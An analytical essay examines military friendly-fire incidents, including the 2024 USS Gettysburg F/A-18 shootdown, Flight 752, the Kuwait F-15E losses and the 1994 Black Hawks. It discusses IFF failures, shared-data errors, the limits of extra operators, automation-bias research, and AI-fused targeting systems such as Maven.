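Gettysburg's IFF had failed often during the deployment, as several operators told investigators. But the ship did not properly report the failures to its superiors, and the shift that took over as the jets were returning did not know that the system was malfunctioning. Investigators attributed the mistake partly to an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

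If the crew had known about the fault, a missing IFF reply would have been weaker evidence of a missile. Suppose a crew initially thinks an incoming track is ten times as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile. If they believe their IFF recognizes 98% of friendly jets, a missing reply is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, and the probability of a missile rises from 9% to 83%. If they know the IFF fails to recognize 30% of friendly jets, a missing reply is only 3.3 times as likely from a missile, and the probability rises to 25%.

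The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed may have done more harm. If the crew initially thought a missile was ten times as likely as a friendly aircraft, a missing IFF reply would raise the probability of a missile to 97%, even if they knew that the IFF missed 30% of friendly aircraft. The crew needed to know both that their IFF was unreliable and that jets were still in the air.

Reduced radar coverage probably added to the confusion. Eyer explains that a cruiser shuts down much of its radar when it launches or recovers a helicopter, to avoid harming the aircraft. He says one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the shutdown, but when the radar picked the jet up again, someone called it a "Vampire", the Navy's code word for an incoming anti-ship missile. The investigation confirms that the ship was operating with reduced radar coverage until shortly before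 it fired. A track that appears suddenly, near the ships and heading toward the carrier, looks more like a missile than one the crew has followed for half an hour.

Eyer also says that the group was under an air-attack warning and that its ships were to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. If so, the label "unknown" gave the jets very little protection. The equipment failed to identify the jets as friendly, and the crew concluded that they were missiles. Nothing in the published findings indicates that a computer labelled them as missiles, as Patriot's software had labelled the Tornado.

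### Who could see that the jets were friendly?

The clearest evidence that others had the correct label comes from the strike group's military lawyer. At 11:25, the minute in which Gettysburg began firing, the lawyer saw "blue tracks", the color for friendly forces, where the ships had reported an enemy cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times, which gives this sequence, does not make clear whether the tracks had been blue all along or had just changed. If they had just changed, the lawyer could hardly have prevented the first launch.

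Truman's flight controllers presumably also knew about the jets, since both were approaching the carrier to land. But the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information, and Gettysburg's crew either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, according to The War Zone. The published passages do not show how the group's other escorts had labelled the jets, or whether the E-2D's crew still identified them as friendly after the plane's radar failed.

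Eyer adds that two people may have known earlier that the jet was friendly. Someone aboard the carrier said so on the air-defense circuit, but did not repeat it forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. Aboard Gettysburg, an operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions, which are independent of IFF, and reported it by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the software. If this is true, saying it aloud might have saved the jet. The published findings do not confirm either account, although they do mention "multiple data points" that should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly.

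Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up persistently when someone else is making a mistake. Unlike Commander Carlson of USS Sides, who said nothing to Vincennes in 1988, people did object in 2024, at least once the firing had begun, but no one acted on their objections.

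### Almost five minutes without an order

The battle watch captain, who follows the fighting for the admiral commanding the strike group, was the officer best placed to act on the warnings. Under the Navy's principle of command by negation, a ship responsible for air defense can fire without asking the admiral, but the admiral or the battle watch captain can overrule it. Because the staff said nothing, Gettysburg was free to continue.

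The battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the engagement was first reported at 11:25. Gettysburg had launched its second missile about a minute after the first, so only an almost immediate order could have prevented that launch. Investigators nevertheless found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. That was a demanding standard, though the first warnings came within the same minute and an order to hold fire takes only seconds to give. The rest of the delay mattered because Gettysburg was also tracking a third friendly aircraft, and for several minutes nobody on the staff told the ship not to fire again.

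The second jet's crew saw the first jet explode and then watched another missile turn toward them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet, close enough to shake it. The Washington Times writes that the missile "deactivated" before impact, but no published finding attributes the miss to anything that Gettysburg or the staff did.

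A helicopter crew also saw a missile pass overhead. They had heard no warning before the launch, according to a Business Insider article that Ubirata Online reposted.

### The captain and the software

Investigators blamed Hodges most. Task & Purpose quotes their finding that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent and could have been prevented by action at multiple levels". They found that he had a poor understanding of what was happening around his ship, that his team could not help him regain a clear understanding, and that some earlier decisions that put him in this position were beyond his control. They also criticized people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*.

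U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the mistake to a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion, and does not mention the equipment. But the investigators' verdict on Hodges cites the "deficient condition" of the ship's IFF and Link 16, although The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed.

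One of the officers who briefed reporters said the software problem with IFF was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in Aegis.

The verdict on Hodges is compatible with the officers' account of the software. Investigators held that he could have understood and reduced the risks from both the faulty equipment and the poorly prepared crew. His ship had been losing IFF and Link 16 for weeks, so he had reason to distrust a missing reply even if he did not know the cause. But he might have distrusted it more if he had known what the engineers knew. According to Eyer, the Navy delivered the software with faults that it did not disclose to the ship, and had known since 2021 that electronic-warfare reports could get stuck. The released findings neither confirm nor refute this. It affects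 how much blame Hodges deserves, because a captain who sees an occasional glitch has less reason for alarm than one who knows that the system can lose the message that identifies a friend.

Hodges left the ship in January 2025, which The Washington Times describes as the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not disclosed what disciplinary action it took against anyone. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the strike group's poor equipment and limited proficiency. He believed a more accurate assessment would have led people to ask more questions and back one another up more effectively.

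### When every ship has the same fault

Warships in a group are supposed to catch one another's mistakes, but a fault in software that two ships share can hide a friendly aircraft from both. Engineers call this a common-cause error.

In the earlier example, a crew that knew about the IFF fault put the probability of a missile at 25%. Suppose a second ship then reports no reply from the aircraft either. If the two ships' IFF failures are independent, the probability rises to 53%. If the same fault keeps both ships from receiving the reply, the probability should stay at 25%. A captain who doesn't know about the shared fault will take the second ship's report as confirmation.

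A report that the aircraft has answered is much stronger evidence than a report that it hasn't, because the fault usually hides real replies and seldom creates false ones. Suppose a friendly jet's track shows a valid reply 70% of the time, and a missile's track shows one by mistake 1% of the time. If a third ship reports a reply, the probability of a missile falls from 53% to less than 2%. Gettysburg's IFF also displayed old replies, which could end up on the wrong track, so 1% may be too low. But even at 10%, the probability of a missile would fall to about 14%. When ships share a fault like this one, a single report of "friend" should count for more than several reports of "unknown". A captain who receives a "friend" report has good reason to hold fire and find out why the labels differ, unless the track is so close that waiting could mean losing the ship.

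The failures were "across the board" but intermittent, so the ships did not necessarily all lose these two jets at the same moment. The blue tracks on the staff's display show that the correct label was available somewhere in the group. The carrier uses a different combat system from the cruiser's, which may have helped, though the published findings do not explain the difference. Other ships could still provide backup that night, but only if someone noticed the disagreement and got the message through.

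It also depended on ships reporting their faults. Staff would naturally blame one cruiser's IFF trouble on its own equipment, but if several ships report the same trouble, they can infer that the software is responsible and warn every captain not to rely on a missing reply. Gettysburg did not report its failures properly, and the strike group had done little about the ones that investigators later found.

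Shared software also makes repairs easier to distribute. Eckstein (2024) reports in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* that by March 2024 the Navy and Lockheed Martin had already given destroyers in the Red Sea updates based on their fights with Houthi missiles and drones. A single release can remove a fault from many ships or introduce one. In December 2025, a year after the shootdown, the officers briefing reporters said work to fix the remaining software faults was still under way.

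## Are units cut off from the network any safer?

Units cut off from the network are probably no safer, although nobody has published the figures that would settle the question. A unit without a data link cannot receive another unit's wrong label, but it also loses most of the information that could correct its own mistakes. It cannot compare its radar with a second one, look up a flight plan it does not already hold, or ask a superior. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had only a voice relay to its battalion. A battery that loses all communications decides whether to fire without outside evidence or supervision.

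Even one answered question can greatly change a crew's assessment of a track. Suppose a crew thinks an unknown track is equally likely to be an airliner or an attacker, and asks a coordination center whether a flight is due there. If the center confirms 95% of airliners and wrongly confirms 2% of attackers, a "yes" cuts the probability of an attacker from 50% to about 2%. If the radio isn't working, the probability stays at 50%, unless the crew has reason to think an enemy is jamming it.

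Isolation keeps a crew's judgment independent. Before the Navy F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, two Patriot batteries and their command post reinforced one another's false belief that a missile was approaching. A battery outside the network would have escaped that influence. But independent judgment protects an aircraft only if someone compares it with another judgment before the crew fires, and an isolated crew fires without that comparison.

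### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 about five minutes after takeoff from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US soldiers in Iraq the same night, and its troops were bracing for a counterstrike, according to Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down Ukrainian jet*.

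Iran raised its air-defense alert at about 4 a.m. and had the military approve departures, World of Aviation reports. At 4:54 the missile unit moved to a new position, according to FlightGlobal. Nobody realigned its radar afterward. The air defense coordination center received Flight 752's flight plan, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020), and the military cleared the airliner to leave at 6:10.

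Iran's civil aviation authority at first put the alignment error at 107 degrees, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), and Canadian investigators later cited an Iranian figure of 105. An error of this kind rotates every aircraft on the screen around the radar. If the true distance to an aircraft is *r* and the error is *θ*, the screen shows the aircraft in the wrong place by

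$$d = 2r\sin(\theta/2)$$

At a true distance of 10 kilometers, an error of 105 degrees puts the aircraft almost 16 kilometers out of place. It also turns the apparent course by 105 degrees, so an airliner flying northwest could appear to be flying east-northeast. Its distance and speed would still be correct, so the track would not look faulty. The crew took the departing airliner for a hostile aircraft or missile heading toward Tehran.

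A flight plan alone might not have corrected them, because no airliner was due where their screen showed this one. A voice call could also have failed, because an officer checking the reported position would have found no aircraft there and might have concluded that the target was too low for civil radar to see. Exchanging whole sets of tracks would have worked much better, because every aircraft on the unit's screen would have been out of place by the same angle. Navies look for this kind of error when they align two ships' radars.

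News reports of Iran's findings differ on how communications failed. WGBH says the operator reported a threat and command never responded, while Echo Live says the crew could not communicate with the command center at all. In both accounts, Iranian procedures required confirmation before firing, so an isolated crew was already supposed to hold fire, but the operator fired anyway.

Canada's government commissioned its own analysis, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, led by Jeff Yaworski, a former senior Canadian intelligence official. The team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, according to CTV News' *Report says fatal Flight 752 crash not planned, but places blame squarely on Iran*, but it rejected Iran's emphasis on one operator.

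The Canadian *Factual Analysis* argues that the unit's immediate commanders should have noticed such a large misalignment. Iranian missile units had to consult their commanders to tell airliners from enemies, so the analysis considers it very likely that the unit had talked to its superiors about flights that left earlier that morning. If so, the crew was not cut off all morning, and its superiors had several chances to find the error. Iran did not respond to Canada's requests for information, so this is an inference from Iran's stated procedures and the advice of military experts.

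The same report's chapter on *Command and Control Failures* adds that a civil-military coordination center had radar data and flight information for Flight 752. This information could have saved the airliner, but Iran has not shown whether anyone sent it to the missile unit or its commanders. It is still unclear whether the obstacle was a broken connection or people who did not pass the information on.

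### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. Kuwaiti time on 2 March 2026 (still 1 March in Washington), three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack. All six crew survived. US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). This led many people to suspect a Patriot battery.

Two days later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with initial reports, that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that one F-15E was flying straight and level when it was hit. That would fit a heat-seeking missile, because the F-15E has no sensor to warn its crew of one. The damage also looked too light for most large ground-launched missiles, according to The War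 Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026).

A video that appeared later that week seems to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. Nobody has confirmed that the video is authentic, but it makes it much less likely that a Patriot was responsible. It does not establish that one pilot shot down all three jets. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, still described that claim as uncorroborated after an Iranian television interview on 17 June.

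In that interview, three Iranian pilots took credit for the confusion, saying they had flown two F-5 fighters below 50 feet to bomb a US base in Kuwait. They had an obvious motive to boast, although CENTCOM had also mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft. A real raid would have given a Kuwaiti pilot good reason to expect enemy jets, but it would not explain why the pilot failed to recognize American ones.

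Both types of aircraft carry IFF. The Aviationist suggests that wrong codes or a malfunction could have left the F-15Es unidentified, but notes that Western air forces normally require a pilot to identify an aircraft by eye when other methods fail. In The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), a former F/A-18 pilot suggested that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that the Kuwaiti pilot might then have "seen what he wanted to see". The former pilot considered even this "bordering on implausible".

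A pilot who had already decided that the whole formation was hostile could have shot down all three jets because of a single mistake. The War Zone finds it highly improbable that anyone would make the same mistake three times at close range, which would be right if the pilot had judged each jet separately. If the chance of misidentifying a jet were 1%, the chance of three independent mistakes would be one in a million.

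Kuwait accepted responsibility, and both countries opened investigations, according to the Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior*. In late September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação Epic Fury* (Valduga, 2026) reported that public information had still not fully explained the misidentification. No published finding establishes what identity data the Kuwaiti pilot received. The pilot may have had no data on the F-15Es, a wrong label from a controller, or a correct label that the pilot ignored.

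### Three ways for sharing to fail

These possibilities call for different remedies, and earlier shootdowns include examples of each.

| Failure | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No shared data | Tornado, 2003 | The battery had no data link and could not see the wider air picture |
| No shared data, on Iran's account | Flight 752, 2020 | The crew fired without an answer from the center that held the flight plan |
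| Wrong shared data | Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Two batteries and their command post agreed on a false missile track |
| Correct shared data, not used | Navy F/A-18F, 2024 | USS Gettysburg fired although others in its group could see friendly labels |
| Unknown | Three F-15Es, 2026 | Nobody has published what data the Kuwaiti pilot had |

The crew of USS Vincennes had two of these failures at once: they spread a wrong report by voice and did not use the correct data in the ship's computer. Flight 752 might belong in a different row. If the unit's commanders had the civil radar data and were talking to the crew that morning, the main failure was that they did not use correct information.

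A new data link directly addresses only the first failure. It would have helped the Tornado's attackers, but the units in the 2003 F/A-18 case and USS Gettysburg were already connected. Connecting an isolated unit also exposes it to other units' mistakes. Connecting is usually still worthwhile for a unit as badly placed as the one near Tehran, but how worthwhile it is for units in general depends on how often each kind of mistake occurs.

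### Why accident counts cannot settle it

Among the cases with a known or probable cause, crews with little or no connection fired in two (the Tornado and Flight 752) and connected crews fired in three (Vincennes, the 2003 F/A-18 and Gettysburg). These numbers do not show that connected crews are more dangerous. The error rate for each group is its number of mistakes, *k*, divided by the number of identifications it made, *N*, so the comparison is

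$$\frac{\text{rate when isolated}}{\text{rate when connected}} = \frac{k_{\text{isolated}}}{k_{\text{connected}}} \times \frac{N_{\text{connected}}}{N_{\text{isolated}}}$$

Accident reports can show what share of accidents involved isolated crews, but not how often those crews make mistakes. Two of the five cases involved isolated crews and three involved connected crews. If isolated crews had made 10,000 identifications and connected crews a million, the isolated crews' accident rate would be 67 times as high. If each group had made a million, it would be one-third lower. Nobody has published either total, and the five cases are well-known incidents, not a complete count.

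Correct decisions rarely leave a public record. A list of accidents would omit Echo, the Patriot battery that held its fire in 2003 after losing contact with its command post, even though its restraint is evidence in favor of isolated crews. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 US aircraft lost or damaged in the war with Iran, including the three F-15Es. It does not estimate how often Kuwaiti crews recognized an American jet and held their fire.

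A small part of the missing total is known for Flight 752, because four other flights left the same airport safely between 5:00 and 5:39, after the missile unit had moved. One mistake in five flights is a rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 72%. Both figures assume the unit was tracking all five flights. If its commanders helped to identify the four earlier flights, as the Canadian team thought likely, those don't count as identifications by an isolated crew.

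The recorded number of mistakes can also be wrong. When a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, the United States at first suspected an Iranian missile. Two days later, CENTCOM blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" in a preliminary assessment (Lee, 2026, *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz Due To Friendly Fire*). It was still unclear whether anything had hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). If investigators had never corrected the first explanation, the loss would have counted as enemy action.

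Isolated units may also differ from connected ones in other ways. The unit that shot down the Tornado lacked one set of IFF codes, and the Iranian unit had a misaligned radar. Both were incompletely prepared, which could have caused mistakes even with a good link. Anyone who simply compared error rates would attribute all such mistakes to isolation.

In a fairer test, similar crews would handle the same simulated traffic with the link on and with it off, and testers would count wrong labels, correct labels and attackers let through. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent identifications without a mistake.

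## Do more operators watching one display provide independent checks?

Extra operators watching the same display give some protection, but much less than one would expect from their number, and almost none against an error they cannot detect from the display.

The case for adding operators rests on the assumptions that each has some chance of noticing a wrong label, that one operator's lapse does not make another's more likely, that an operator who notices will speak up, and that someone who can stop the launch will listen in time. The assumption about lapses fails when all the operators see the same processed data, because the others also see whatever misled the first.

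### The arithmetic of shared error

If five operators each catch a wrong label half the time, and their errors are independent, all five miss it in about 3% of cases (0.5⁵).

Now suppose that in 30% of cases nothing on the display contradicts the label. A data link may have delivered only the word "hostile", for example, while the reason to doubt it stayed on the ship that sent it. Nobody can catch those errors by watching harder. If *h* is the share of errors the display hides, *m* is the chance that one operator misses a visible error and *n* is the number of operators, the chance that all of them miss is

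$$P(\text{all miss}) = h + (1-h)\,m^n$$

| Operators | Errors missed if the display hides nothing | Errors missed if it hides 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 25% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30.1% |

Even with the flawed display, a second operator is well worth having, but a tenth would catch only about one in 440 of the errors that the first nine missed. No number of operators using this display can bring the share of errors missed below 30%. If a sixth operator had a separate source of evidence and could catch half of all errors, including the hidden ones, the share missed would fall from 32% to 16%.

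Testing operators one at a time would not reveal that they all miss the same errors. Suppose 30% of errors cannot be seen on the display, and each operator catches 71% of the rest, or about half of all errors. Five such operators together would miss about 30% of errors. Five operators who each caught half of all errors independently would miss only about 3%, but their individual test scores would be the same.

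More watchers also raise more false alarms. If each of five operators independently objects to 5% of correct "hostile" labels, and a single objection stops a launch, the crew will hold fire against 23% of real attackers. A crew could require a majority instead, but *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that voting works only if the voters are right more often than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that even an unlimited number of voters will get a case wrong if shared circumstances push each voter's chance of being right below one half. Shared influences that only add noise merely slow the improvement. The paper also gives the number of independent voters to which a correlated group is equivalent:

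$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

Here *γ* is the correlation between two voters' errors. When *γ* is 0.3, five voters are equivalent to 2.3 independent voters, and no group is equivalent to more than 3.3.

### Two people, one automated aid

Crews can also miss an error when evidence of it is in plain view. Skitka's 1990s report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They steered, watched a map and some gauges, and pressed a button when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced the events. The experimenters told these students that the gauges were always right and the aid sometimes wrong.

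The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. Psychologists call such a miss an omission error. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average, which is a commission error. Even so, the aid raised the average score from about 84 correct responses to 89.

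In a second experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot shared the monitoring and worked through multiplication problems. Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six, and the pairs did no better than the individuals. If two students had watched independently, each as well as the average participant, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 events. An experiment with 48 individuals and 48 pairs would probably have detected an advantage that large.

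The multiplication task may have kept many co-pilots from watching the gauges. That limits what we can conclude from the experiment about a second person with nothing else to do, but operators in a combat information center usually have other work too. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Training that explained both kinds of error cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 but did not affect omissions.

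In a study published in 2001, Mosier and colleagues also examined two-person crews of professional pilots at NASA's Ames center. According to Skitka, automation bias persisted in these crews. The Ames study had no comparison group of pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot prevented any errors.

In an earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, airline pilots who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But the experimenters' own attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so the pilots who felt accountable may simply have been more careful people. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, much as Vincennes's watchstanders recalled a descent.

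### Teams that use AI advice

Newer experiments have had mixed results on whether groups resist a machine's mistakes better than individuals do. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups, each planned to have three members. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that was right in 57% of the cases the study drew on. Groups followed the advice more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were not significantly more accurate.

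The chat logs suggest that this was partly because some groups used the algorithm to break ties when members disagreed, which ended disagreements that might have led to a closer look. Groups whose members had more varied ways of judging defendants relied on the algorithm less, but they had no better evidence and were no more accurate.

*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 46 students who worked on 19 logic puzzles. A simulated AI gave the right answer to 13 of them (68%). Individuals with its advice scored 69%, while teams of four scored 75% or 79%, depending on whether they talked before or after seeing the advice. The teams also abandoned correct answers for the AI's wrong ones less often than individuals did. There were only six teams, and their advantage over the AI alone was not statistically significant.

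Everyone in this experiment answered alone before seeing the advice, so each team began with four separate opinions. Participants who worked individually also followed this order, so it can't by itself explain why teams beat them. The type of task may matter more. A student who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can prove that a defendant will reoffend. Similarly, an operator can point out a track's rising altitude to the others, but has no such evidence to show them if the track merely seems suspicious.

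*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which people never see the AI's answer. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In simulations using more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos, the method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

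When the AI was wrong, however, the method was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice. If the first person was right and the AI wrong, the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time. The second person hadn't seen the AI's answer, so could not have copied it. People also tended to misjudge the cases that the AI got wrong. In air defense, a friendly jet with a dead transponder may be such a case.

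Greater operator skill helps somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors who saw a wrong AI label made the wrong decision 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for lay people. Richer displays may not help at all. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they did not help people tell good advice from bad. The participants who followed correct advice most often (77% of the time, against 68%) also overrode wrong advice less often (35%, against 44%).

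### The Black Hawks over Iraq

In 1994, two US F-15 pilots mistakenly shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. The people who could have caught the mistake were not all looking at the same display. Some of them had the correct information, but nobody used it to stop the attack.

GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reports that the Black Hawks were carrying officials through a no-fly zone that a US-led coalition enforced. The crew of an AWACS radar plane over Turkey knew that the helicopters had entered the zone, but the F-15 pilots, whose job was to search the zone for hostile aircraft before other flights arrived, did not.

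The pilots picked up two radar contacts and could not identify them with IFF. They reported unknown contacts to the AWACS twice. Its crew had access to electronic data showing friendly aircraft in the area but did not tell the pilots. Each pilot then flew past the helicopters once, at a speed, height and distance that made it unlikely they could see the markings. The lead pilot took the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman had been unable to identify them but did not say so. Each pilot fired one missile. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency and did not hear the radio calls.

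The AWACS crew included a mission crew commander, a senior director who supervised the controllers, one controller for aircraft traveling to and from the zone, and another for aircraft inside it. An officer known as the Airborne Command Element was also aboard and had authority to call off an attack. The pilots were supposed to report unknown aircraft to this officer. A commander had reminded them of the rule about a week earlier, after F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off another intercept. The pilots did not follow the rule this time either. Officials told GAO there had been no need to hurry, since the helicopters threatened nobody. Time pressure therefore explains much less here than it does aboard Vincennes.

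The AWACS crew did not think the Army helicopters were their responsibility. The encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* reports that when investigators asked who was responsible for tracking the helicopters, the mission crew commander did not know, and the senior director replied, "No one is responsible." When they asked the Airborne Command Element what he did when the pilots reported seeing two Hinds, he said, "I did nothing."

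Snook's *Friendly Fire* explains why so many people who could have helped did not. Snook, an Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, found no single culprit. The operation had divided the work among specialists, but nobody integrated it. Aboard the AWACS, each person could suppose that a colleague was watching the helicopters. Snook also describes a "practical drift", in which each unit gradually adapts the written rules to its daily work until the units' habits are no longer compatible. The Black Hawks, for instance, were using the wrong IFF code for the zone. GAO found that this should not have prevented every reply, and a later Air Force analysis could not establish why the fighter pilots received none.

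A larger crew can be less likely to report a mistake than a single controller, because each member may expect someone else to speak. Suppose a lone controller who sees a mistake reports it 90% of the time. If five controllers see it and each reports it only 20% of the time, the chance that at least one reports it is 67%.

Leveson, Allen and Storey attribute the same shootdown to inadequate control at every level of the organization in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. On either analysis, adding another controller whose duty was no clearer would have changed little. Days after USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 in 2024, the Maritime Safety Innovation Lab compared the two cases in *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024). The Navy later criticized the strike group for its lack of forceful backup, which supports the comparison, although Gettysburg's equipment was also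 faulty.

### When a second person does catch the error

Crews may still be useful as a safeguard. Airlines developed crew resource management, a form of teamwork training, after investigators faulted crews for a number of accidents. According to Shively, Lachter and colleagues, it teaches pilots to draw on their colleagues' opinions and particular skills. Johnson's *Human Error and Group Work* quotes research in which captains of crews that made fewer errors stated more of their plans aloud and asked for more information. This doesn't prove that talking prevents errors, since good captains may both talk more and have crews that make fewer errors, but a colleague can object to a plan only after hearing it.

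People can also catch a machine's mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people who reviewed court cases with AI help caught most of the AI's errors. They accepted some wrong recommendations, but the help prevented more mistakes than it caused.

A shared aid can make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, the combined judgment of unassisted participants was right 70.5% of the time, about five percentage points below what independent errors would have produced. For one group that had AI help during the task, the combined judgment was right 82.6% of the time, and the shortfall was about two points. The unassisted participants already shared many mistakes, and the AI probably corrected many of them. A good shared air picture could do the same for crews, but they would then be most exposed when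 the picture itself was wrong.

The clearest success in air defense is Alpha, the Patriot battery that held its fire in 2003. Its officers were using the same system that had produced the wrong label, but they had time to examine the flight data behind the label and did so.

### A test for a second operator

A second operator is valuable to the extent that they catch errors the first one *missed*. With the display that hides 30% of errors, an operator catches 35% of all errors but only 27% of those a colleague has already missed. Three questions help to show whether a particular second operator is an independent check:

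1. If the first operator's source is wrong, could the second operator's evidence still be right?
2. Did the second operator reach a judgment before learning the first one's?
3. Is it the second operator's job to object, and can the objection reach someone able to stop the launch in time?

If the answer to the first question is no, agreement between the two adds almost nothing. If only the second answer is no, the operator may still find the error but is more likely to go along with it. The third question matters because a correct judgment can't prevent a launch if nobody hears it.

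| Possible check | Separate evidence? | Judged first? | Able and expected to object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes's watchstanders, 1988 | Yes, if they read their consoles | Probably not | Yes |
| Sides's operators, 1988 | Yes, their own radar | Unclear | Their conclusion did not reach their captain in time |
| F-15 wingman, 1994 | Yes, a separate look | Probably not | Yes, but the wingman stayed silent |
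| AWACS crew, 1994 | Yes, knowledge of the flight | Yes | Able, but did not think it was their job |
| Second Patriot battery, 2003 | Partly: another radar, same software | Unclear | Yes |
| Alpha Battery's officers, 2003 | Yes, the flight data | No | Yes, and they held fire |

Appointing someone to argue the other side addresses only the third question. Chiang, Lu and colleagues studied a version in which a language model plays the objector (*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*). Such a role can make dissent easier, but an objector who sees only the shared display still can't find an error that isn't visible on it.

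Exercises could measure how independent a crew's checks are, but comparing two operators is a weak test. If testers planted 100 wrong labels, the first operator in the example would miss 65. The second would catch about 18 of those, compared with 23 if the two operators' lapses were independent, and chance alone could produce that gap. A better exercise would plant the error in the shared source, so that every screen shows the same wrong label, and record whether anyone objects before the simulated launch.

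## What do AI-fused targeting pictures do, and where do their labels come from?

An AI-fused targeting picture is a map of objects and proposed targets that software builds from satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and older databases. Machine learning produces some of its labels, but others come from records that people entered years ago. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 appears to have begun with one of those old records.

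### Systems in use

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to find objects in drone video with machine learning. Albon (2024) reports in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a five-year contract in 2024 was meant to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March, the deputy defense secretary ordered the department to make it a formal program of record by the end of the fiscal year. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

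Maven brings these sources together in one program, where staff can also plan strikes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can suggest targets, help rank them and help match them with munitions. Maven uses computer-vision models to look for objects in images and large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarize documents. The published accounts don't make clear whether the ranking also uses machine learning or follows written rules.

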